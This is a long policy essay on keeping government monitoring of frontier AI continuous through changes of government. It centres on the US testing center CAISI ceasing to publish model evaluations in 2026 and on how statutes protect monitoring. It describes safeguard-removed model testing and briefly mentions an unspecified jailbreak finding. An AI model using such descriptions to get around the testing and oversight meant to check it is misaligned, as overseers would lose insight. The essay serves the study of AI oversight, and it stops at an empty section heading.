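# Keeping public monitoring of frontier AI continuous through changes of government

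## What public monitoring of frontier AI consists of

Public monitoring of frontier AI means that governments repeatedly check what the most capable AI systems can do and what has gone wrong with them, then publish the findings. Statistical offices do something similar for prices and employment. Monitoring of AI is new. The United States and Britain set up their testing bodies in 2023, California's law on incident reports took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. Much of the work still depends on decisions that a new president, minister or budget committee can reverse.

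A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group keeps changing. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 clearly belonged to it, but by December newer models had overtaken both. Legislators need a fixed definition, and California and New York have based theirs on computing power. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's RAISE Act covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The legal definition can differ from the everyday one. As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross a fixed threshold without being anywhere near the best, while a very capable model that was trained efficiently could stay below it.

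### Capability monitoring and incident monitoring

Capability monitoring means testing AI models repeatedly to track what they can do, especially in dangerous areas such as cyberattack and biology. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, has tracked models' hacking skills this way since 2023. In mid-2026 it measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones, which run only under their developers' control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the method. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, found an earlier closed model with about the same success rate, and counted the months between the two release dates. They used only 70 of UK AISI's 96 tasks so that they could compare the new scores with earlier ones. The Chinese model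 GLM-5.2 was four months behind on these tasks and nearly seven months behind on a longer simulated attack on a company network. The gap had been six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025.

Incident monitoring means collecting, checking and publishing reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems. For example, if a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt, the California statute, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the developer to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. The office reviews the reports and, from 2027, must produce an anonymized summary of them each year.

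Testing and incident reporting each catch problems that the other misses. A test can reveal a dangerous skill before anyone has misused it, but only if the testers thought to look for that skill. Incident reports can include problems that nobody anticipated, but their number depends on who reports, so it may rise because there is more harm or only because companies are reporting more diligently.

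### The case for government measurement, as of 2021

The argument that governments should monitor AI is older than any of the bodies that now do it. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made it in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models governments now test. They pointed out that governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but called together a group of experts when they wanted to know something about AI, which was slow and left nothing in place for the next time.

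Whittlestone and Clark based their remedy on a distinction between measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time so that changes become visible. Their example was face recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades showed that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others worked unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested more than a hundred such systems and found large demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted this kind of measurement to be continuous, rather than limited to one-off studies like these.

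They also wanted governments to own the monitoring. Universities and companies could do much of the work under contract, but officials should set the objectives and keep the core datasets, so that the results would fit policy needs and the state would gain people who understood the technology. They thought a government mandate would better guarantee long-term focus, because think tanks and companies can drop a project at will. Amazon, for example, ran a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items off shelves, then retired it, which ended a regular public measure of what robots could do. They believed Amazon did so because progress had been disappointing.

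The paper predicted that if governments did not act, companies would exploit the lack of oversight, officials would be taken by surprise and legislate hastily, and industry would fund measurement schemes that served its own interests.

Parts of the paper have dated. Most of its examples concern bias and image recognition, and Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test only what an ordinary customer could buy, whereas today's testing bodies make agreements with developers. Their argument that monitoring would last depends on its being mandated, but the two best-known testing bodies that governments have founded since 2021 began without a statute. Whittlestone and Clark feared that a measurement office would have no connection to real decisions. They had little reason at the time to consider that a later government might stop an office that was working well.

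More recent papers express much more alarm. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments cannot know when to restrain AI development unless they track capabilities, and that developers should have to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. It warns that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It also concedes that existing benchmarks often miss the capabilities that matter, which limits every program described below.

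### Six links and four kinds of interruption

A monitoring program is easiest to understand as a chain of six links:

1. A mandate, the legal instrument that tells a body to do its work. It may be a statute, an executive order or a minister's decision.
2. Money. The US testing center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).
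3. People: specialists who can build and run the tests, and someone to lead them. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the office that will administer it got its first full-time employee only the following September.
4. Collection, which means access to the models for testers and a flow of reports about incidents. Developers may provide either voluntarily or because the law compels them. California chose compulsion for reports because, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page puts it, not all developers were providing reporting that was "consistent and sufficient".
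5. Publication of the results.
6. A series, that is, measurements of the same thing, made in comparable ways at successive dates.

Public monitoring depends on a law, a budget, staff, fresh data, permission to publish and results that can be compared over time. If any of these fails, monitoring stops as far as the public is concerned. A body that has the rest but can't publish looks from outside much like one that has closed. Comparability is the easiest to overlook. After a missing year or a change of method, which statisticians call a break in the series, an office may publish as much as before and still be unable to tell whether models became more dangerous in between. UK AISI's figure of four to seven months would be much less informative without the earlier figure of six to ten months.

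Public monitoring can be interrupted in four ways. Ending means that a program closes with no plan to resume. Suspension means that work stops for a time, for instance because the budget has lapsed and staff have to go home. Silence means that work continues but the results are not published. Distortion means that published content is changed for reasons other than accuracy. Renaming a program is not an interruption in itself, although it may accompany any of these.

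How monitoring is interrupted affects how easily it can be repaired. Ending or suspending it leaves a gap in the data that is hard to fill later. A tester who missed a closed model can test it a year later only if its developer still offers it unchanged. A gap can also miss large changes in capability. In April 2026 alone, UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from two models.

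Withholding results does less damage to the record, because the results still exist and a later government could release them, but nobody else can use them while they are current. The US center is the current example. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays accounts that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on leading models. Distorting results may do the most lasting damage, because it leaves no visible gap in the record. Readers who learn of it later can't tell which figures are wrong, so they stop trusting the accurate ones too. ABC News reported in November 2026 that some critics fear officials could alter or mute the US center's findings to suit the industry.

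### The monitoring bodies at the end of 2026

The US testing center is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still its best-known name, in June 2025. It was renamed again after an order of 29 September 2026 that, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the center's tasks: making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessing foreign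 systems.

CAISI had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Earlier that year, the bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, had argued that it was unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported.

UK AISI also dates from 2023 and was originally called the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it, and no act of Parliament establishes it.

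The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. The Commission set up the Office by decision in 2024, but the Office's monitoring powers come from legislation, the EU's AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, and requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Office.

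In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers and members of the public under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, along with companies' summaries of their own risk assessments. The Act does not make it responsible for testing AI models. The office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. The entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives no end date for this duty and lists deadlines up to 2038.

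New York's counterpart, DIGIT, is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, also established by statute. Its first full-time employee is the deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who came from an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Enforcement begins in January 2027, and the first annual report is due a year later.

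Outside government, nonprofit organisations test models and publish the results. METR, in California, measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, and Epoch AI keeps public records of benchmark scores. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, collects incidents largely from press reports, and Whittlestone and Clark cited it as a model for governments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, runs a similar monitor of news coverage. No statute requires the nonprofits to continue or companies to cooperate with them, but a new administration cannot simply order them to stop.

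### Why public results matter separately from secret ones

A government can learn a great deal without publishing anything. A confidential test may lead a developer to fix a flaw before release, and some evidence about weapons or cyberattacks has to remain classified. Whittlestone and Clark accepted this in 2021. Companies also have trade secrets, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help attackers. For these reasons, both state laws keep sensitive details out of the yearly summaries.

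But people without access to unpublished findings cannot use them. This affects legislators first, because they have to decide whether a testing body deserves more money or AI companies need new rules. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI's reports had stopped appearing. California partly addresses this problem. According to CalMatters (2025), the state's incident reports are closed to public records requests, but their contents can go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The statute permits the state to share them but does not require it.

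Buyers are in a weaker position, because nobody briefs them privately. Car buyers in the United States can look up a vehicle's results in government crash tests. If the government doesn't publish its evaluations of AI models, a hospital choosing one has nothing comparable and must rely on figures from the seller or a nonprofit.

When public monitoring stops, researchers lose material to build on. The Gender Shades project, for example, used a dataset and a method of analysis that NIST had developed earlier. Governments without their own testing body also lose estimates they could use. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for those who defend computer networks, and its estimate of that lag is useful in any country if it is published.

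Publication also lets outsiders check the monitor. In November 2026, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the US administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about its voluntary testing arrangements, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September after a lawsuit. CAISI still publishes some material. In December 2026, NIST was inviting comments on the center's draft guide to measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The guide can help other testers improve their work, but it contains no findings about any particular model.

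## How the US testing center stopped publishing most of its results

Until June 2026, CAISI published findings about particular models. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, appeared on 1 May. By 9 June, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to stop publishing such findings. Congress had passed no law on the matter, and the center kept its budget and continued testing.

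### Founding, and a first change of president

The Commerce Department created the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI*, President Joe Biden had directed the department to set up the institute to help with the duties that his executive order on AI had assigned to Commerce. The institute's authority came from that direction, which a later president could withdraw without asking Congress.

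The institute survived the change of president in January 2025, but Kelly announced her departure in early February. NIST's own director had left at the start of the year, and Fortune (2025) reported that neither body had a permanent head at a time when staff feared layoffs. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. Lutnick complained at the time that his predecessors had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

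The new administration also wanted the center to publish. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate". The center published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September. Publication therefore continued through the change of government and stopped almost a year and a half later, while the same president and commerce secretary were still in office.

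### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, but he was gone after four days. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

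Accounts differ on why Commerce replaced Burns. The department told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*) that it had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. It gave no further reason. According to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight*, the administration pushed him out because of his ties to Anthropic. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly out of hostility to the company. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

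The White House may have gained a more lasting role in the center at about the same time. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House, The Information* (2026) relayed a senior Commerce official's statement to The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on computer security. The official said the invitation came six months earlier, which would be April. If that is right, Cairncross already had a part in running the center when he reportedly helped to stop its reports in June.

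### The page that disappeared

On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* also made a rare disclosure, that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the developers had not yet released. Companies often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what a model could do when it did not refuse. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

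Three days later, on a Friday, the center took the announcement down. Lawfare, citing the Washington Post, attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House and repeated a description of relations between Commerce and the president's national security aides as a "knife fight". *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the page's address showed an error message the following Monday and later redirected to CAISI's main site. A person familiar with the situation told Axios that staff were given no explanation for the instruction to remove the page (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). Neither the White House nor Commerce would say on the record why the page was removed or whether the testing program was continuing.

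Deleting the announcement removed the government's own statement of which companies had agreed to testing. The announcement contained no test results, so deleting it hid no dangerous details about any model. Axios linked the deletion to a wider dispute over whether advanced testing belonged in a civilian department such as Commerce or with the security agencies. Officials also contradicted each other about how much testing there should be. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that future models might go through a process like the one for new drugs, and colleagues quickly played the idea down.

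### Executive Order 14409

Trump settled part of the dispute on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He put three officials in charge of assessing frontier models: the treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. He gave them 60 days to complete two tasks.

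The first was to develop a classified set of tests for models' advanced hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would then decide which models qualified. The second was to design a voluntary framework for developers. They could ask whether a model under development qualified and, if it did, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump wrote into the order that this part does not authorize compulsory licensing.

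The order does not mention CAISI. While designing the process, the three leaders must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. The order also lists the people the NSA's director should consult for the later decision about a particular model, and none of them are from Commerce. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed Trump was giving a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

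Trump's order is narrower than its effects on CAISI might suggest. Its secret benchmarking covers only hacking ability, not biology, where CAISI also had a role, or propaganda in Chinese models. The instruction to withhold CAISI's reports came separately from the order.

Two weeks after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration had undermined trust in its capacity to oversee AI risks by gutting agencies and being open to outside interests.

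### The instruction to stop

The Journal first reported the story on 9 June, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized it. Officials including Cairncross had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the executive order. They worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

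The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the instruction is not public. The White House did not deny the report. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Transformer and the Associated Press, whose November story ABC News carried, both later treated the halt in publication as a fact. The halt is therefore fairly well established, but its exact scope is not. The reporting does not show whether it covered foreign models, joint work with other governments or already finished reports.

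The length of the pause is also unclear. The Journal called it a pause during implementation, and the order's 60 days for the benchmarking process and the voluntary framework ended on 1 August. Yet ABC News was still reporting in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Either the administration did not yet consider the order implemented, or the pause had continued after implementation.

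Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators wrote that officials had later described the concern as a narrow "jailbreak" finding, meaning someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model in question only days before it went offline. Customers who lost access had no government report to help them judge whether the danger justified the shutdown.

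### What still came out

NIST still published some of CAISI's work after the reported instruction. In July, it posted a preliminary assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment included an unfavorable finding about the model's safeguards. In December, NIST was still seeking comments on CAISI's draft guide to measuring uplift.

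As far as the public record shows, the center stopped regularly reporting on individual models under its own name. The Kimi K3 assessment, produced jointly with UK AISI, is the last evaluation of a particular model that appears in the coverage. There are several possible reasons it was still published. Kimi K3 is foreign, so publishing its weaknesses embarrassed no American company. Its weights are open, so other testers could check the same things. UK AISI was not under the White House's orders and might have published the assessment alone.

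CAISI's latest published evaluations of Chinese models reportedly no longer contained results on propaganda and censorship, which the administration's own Action Plan had asked it to study. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), raised the omission in August, citing press reports, in a letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).

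Security concerns make this omission hard to explain. The center published its findings on hacking ability, the subject on which a public report might most plausibly help an attacker, but reportedly left out its findings on how often a Chinese chatbot repeats party slogans, which would help no attacker. The Action Plan left room for discretion with the words "as appropriate", and the center may have had an ordinary reason, such as a lack of time in a preliminary assessment. But the administration has not publicly explained the omission in any of the statements that reporters obtained.

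It is also unclear how much the center had published before June. NIST's announcement gave a total of more than 40 completed evaluations but not the number made public. A letter from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cites two, the DeepSeek evaluations of September 2025 and May 2026, and there were probably others. But some of the 40 covered unreleased models, and the center was testing many of the models under confidential agreements with their developers. Even before June, the center probably published only a small share of its evaluations, so counting 40 lost reports would exaggerate the damage done by the June instruction. Still, those few published reports were most of what outsiders had from the center.

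### Objections from Congress and from OpenAI

Budd wrote first, on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and copied Lutnick, whose department houses the center. He accepted much of the administration's case, praising the NSA's expertise and agreeing that adversaries might steal American technology or feed models malicious instructions. He asked only that CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and that they allow it to publish "to the extent possible".

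His argument was mostly about competition. Open findings help other researchers and the companies that build benchmarks, he wrote, and CAISI's reports had shown publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. The reports had also warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. If evaluations are secret, companies deciding which model to build on get neither the comparisons nor the warnings.

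The five senators who wrote on 3 August were more concerned with secret decisions than with secret reports. They asked the administration which agencies evaluate models, what part CAISI plays, and whether independent experts could join the benchmarking, but did not mention the halt in publication. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, a format that would also be reasonable for the test results.

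Khanna's letter of 13 August was the most direct. He asked Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns and Fall, the deletion of the agreements page and the block on assessment reports, and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He set a deadline of 1 September. When the AP asked the White House specific questions about the center that autumn, it received only a general statement about the president's AI policy.

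OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the Journal's story, and by August it was asking policymakers to give the center more money and support. It was defending the center more than objecting to secrecy. A company may well prefer dealing with one competent technical office in Washington to dealing with several rival ones, whether or not that office publishes. Still, OpenAI's support suggests that not every large developer was pressing to weaken CAISI.

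### From Fall's resignation to the Super Intelligence Force

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department had introduced Fall in April simply as the center's "next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, also took over as acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but there still wasn't one in November.

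In the autumn Trump reorganized AI policy around the term "super intelligence". He signed The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September, the day he met AI executives in Washington. By the next day the Commerce Department had updated NIST's main AI page, which dates from 2017 and is now titled "Super intelligence". After the center was renamed, the halt in publication continued and the director's post remained vacant.

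President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its purpose is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar". In September he had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

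Meanwhile, the center was moving closer to the White House. On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, the AP cited two former officials who said that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same plan at different stages. Under an informal arrangement, CAISI would formally remain part of the Commerce Department, but the people directing its work would be outside the department.

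### The case for secrecy and the case for closeness

The security case for withholding results is stronger than the center's defenders sometimes admit. CAISI often tested models with their safeguards off, so its results could show what an attacker would gain by bypassing them. A hostile government might learn from a detailed public report which model was worth stealing and which tasks to use it for. The Journal's story also came at an awkward time, the week Anthropic released a public version of Mythos after first restricting the model to selected organizations.

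But this is an argument for withholding particular details. It doesn't explain why officials removed a page that only named the companies taking part, or why findings on propaganda should stay private. It would also have justified withholding the hacking results for Kimi K3, which were published. The dispute over who should control testing explains the deleted page better than the danger of the information does. Both motives probably contributed to the withholding of the reports, but the available evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

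The argument for moving the center closer to the president is that it lacks influence where it is. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders nearer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Others told the AP that the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer's account of the summer partly supports them. CAISI had tested Anthropic's model and Fall had held technical meetings with the company, but the decisions to block and then restore access came out of a struggle among more powerful officials, and the evaluations seem to have had little effect on the outcome.

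A testing body can work closely with political leaders and still publish. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute publishes regularly. But in Washington, one of the two officials who would oversee the center's leaders is Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop its reports. In the November letter reported by The Information, his office also refused to hand over documents about the voluntary testing framework. Greater influence inside the government may be worth having, but there is little reason to expect the center to publish more under these managers.

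Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Some critics fear altered findings, but none of the reporting shows that anyone has changed a result. The missing propaganda findings are the closest thing to an altered result, because an evaluation that leaves out a subject can mislead readers who don't know that earlier ones covered it.

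### Which links failed

Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as it always had. Its agreements with companies had survived a renegotiation under the new administration, and it had kept its small annual appropriation. It retained technical staff better than leaders. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in the summer, but the AP noted departures, and the center had gone through two directors in four months.

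CAISI kept all its tasks on paper, but Trump gave the most urgent one, judging how dangerous a new model's hacking skills are, to agencies that do it in secret. Because no statute established the center, he could do this without Congress, whose members were only beginning to work on a bill.

The center stopped publishing, apart from guidance documents and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, and this broke the public series of test results. The internal series may be intact. If staff have kept using comparable tests since June, a later administration could release the results and close most of the gap. But releasing them would not be enough if the center has changed its methods or lost the people who understood them.

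## The legal mandate: what a statute protects and what it does not

Members of both parties want to establish CAISI by statute, reasonably expecting that a center created by Congress would be harder to close than one set up by a commerce secretary. But in June 2026, officials left CAISI open and told it to stop publishing. A statute would have prevented that only if it had required the center to publish, which can depend on whether the law says "shall" or "may".

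### The ladder of mandates

The weakest mandate is a minister's decision, which the same minister or a successor can reverse in a day without a vote. UK AISI rests on such a decision, and CAISI rests on one made by a US commerce secretary.

An executive order is somewhat stronger, because a department head can't drop work that the president has assigned. But any president can revoke one without Congress, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term. No law protected CAISI, which survived the revocation because the new administration found a use for it.

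A statute that permits an activity, usually with the word "may", gives an agency authority that only the legislature can take away. But it doesn't oblige anyone to use that authority, so an official who dislikes the work can stop it without breaking the law.

A statute that requires an agency to act, usually with the word "shall", creates a duty that a president can't lift alone. Repealing the statute takes the agreement of both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Courts can also enforce the duty under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets them compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such suits to discrete actions that the law requires, so a judge can order an agency to deliver an overdue report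 but can't order it to monitor AI well.

The strongest mandate is a statute that requires an agency to publish a specific document by a set date, because anyone can then see when the agency has failed to do so. California's law on frontier AI comes close by requiring a yearly public summary of incident reports. The governor can't cancel this requirement alone, although the legislature could repeal it and Congress could override it.

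One common clause weakens a statutory command by making it depend on funding. H.R. 8516, a House bill on CAISI (text reproduced by Bill Sponsor), would order NIST's director to establish the center "subject to the availability of appropriations". If Congress provided no money, the director would have no duty to act. Even without such a clause, a statute can remain in force while the office it created has no money to operate, as happened with Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment.

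The other is a sunset clause, which ends the statute on a set date. Statutes usually last because Congress finds it hard to agree on anything, including repeal. Under a sunset clause, that difficulty can end the program, because Congress must agree to renew it.

### Evidence on which agencies and programs survive

Political scientists once thought US agencies were almost impossible to abolish. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. But this comparison leaves out every agency that was created after 1923 and had disappeared by 1973.

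David Lewis avoided this problem in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following agencies from their creation. Of those founded in the United States between 1946 and 1997, 62% had ended by the end of that period. Lewis used survival analysis to estimate the risk that a surviving agency would end in the next year, and how that risk varied with circumstances. He found that the risk rose when an agency's political opponents came to power.

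In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management in the United States* (2004), Lewis found that agencies lasted longer when their founders had better insulated them from the president, for instance by placing them outside the cabinet departments or putting a board in charge instead of one administrator.

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, studied programs rather than agencies, tracing every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003. A program was more likely to be ended when the partisan makeup of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that enacted it. A statute therefore shifts part of the risk from presidential elections to congressional ones.

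These correlations probably overstate the effect of legal design. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) examined 425 agencies and found that those created by executive action were significantly less insulated from the president than those created by legislation. An agency created by legislation had supporters in Congress from the start, and they may keep it alive whatever its charter contains. If they do, a statistical model will overestimate the charter's effect. Researchers can't easily adjust for this because the strength of an agency's political support is hard to measure. Presidents also create some bodies for temporary purposes, and those would end early under any design.

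There may also be a bias in the other direction, which could make insulation look less effective than it is. Legislators have more reason to insulate an agency if they expect it to face opposition, so insulated agencies may have more opponents than others. Neither Lewis's data nor Berry and colleagues' can show how far the two biases cancel out.

A bigger limitation for AI monitoring is that these studies mainly count closures. CAISI still has a budget, staff and a place in NIST, so it would count as surviving in a study like Lewis's. The statistics are evidence about how a statute affects the risk that a government will close a program, but they are very little help in judging whether a statute keeps the program publishing, or publishing honestly.

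### Two federal reports interrupted in 2025

The National Climate Assessment is a good test of what a legal requirement with a deadline can do. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires a council of federal agencies to submit a scientific assessment to the president and Congress at least every four years. The assessment must interpret the findings of federal research, analyze the effects of global change on subjects including agriculture, energy and human health, and project major trends 25 to 100 years ahead.

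A government had already missed the deadline once. The first assessment came out in 2000, so the next was due in 2004, but President George W. Bush's administration planned a series of 21 narrower reports instead. Environmental groups sued, and in August 2007 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully withheld the assessment and ordered it to deliver one by the end of May 2008. The government delivered it two days before the court's deadline, so the statute did secure an assessment, but about three and a half years late.

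In April 2025 NASA ended its contract with ICF, the consulting firm that supplied most of the staff coordinating the sixth assessment. Later that month the administration emailed the assessment's nearly 400 authors, most of them volunteers, to dismiss them, saying that its scope was "currently being reevaluated" in accordance with the 1990 Act. At the end of June the website holding the earlier assessments went offline. NASA at first indicated that it would host them, then announced in July that it had no legal obligation to do so because the program had met its duty by presenting the reports to Congress.

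NASA's argument has some merit. The Act requires the council to submit the assessment to the president and Congress, but it doesn't require anyone to keep it on a public website. It also doesn't name authors or set the size of the staff. The administration could therefore remove most of the authors and staff and hide most of the results before missing any deadline. The fifth assessment came out in November 2023, so the sixth is due in November 2027. Until then, opponents can't point to an overdue report as they did under Bush.

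The Act also gives little protection against distortion. An administration could meet the deadline with a report by authors chosen for their conclusions. In August 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the administration was reviewing the published assessments and would issue updated versions. Anyone who challenged their content in court would have a much harder case than the groups that sued over a missing document.

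The Department of Agriculture's annual report on household food security had no comparable protection. No statute required the department to publish it every year. The report estimated how many American households had trouble affording enough food, using a national survey that began in 1995. It grew out of the National Nutrition Monitoring and Related Research Act of 1990, which required a ten-year plan for monitoring nutrition. That plan included the task of recommending a standard way to measure food insecurity.

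In September 2025 the department announced that it would end the report after the edition covering 2024. It called such studies redundant, costly and politicized, and complained that food insecurity had barely changed while spending on food aid had risen sharply. It also promised to keep prioritizing its statutory requirements, which suggests that it did not consider this report one of them.

An unchanging figure is an odd reason to stop measuring, since a series can be used to show whether spending has an effect. But the department didn't have to defend its reasoning to a judge, and it ended three decades of comparable figures with a press release. The climate assessment has also lost its authors and its website, but its supporters can still sue if no report appears by the end of November 2027.

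Such a lawsuit would be much less useful for AI. The Commerce Department had not yet founded its testing center three and a half years before December 2026, and an evaluation obtained through a court after that long a delay would describe models that few people still used.

### What three bills would require of CAISI

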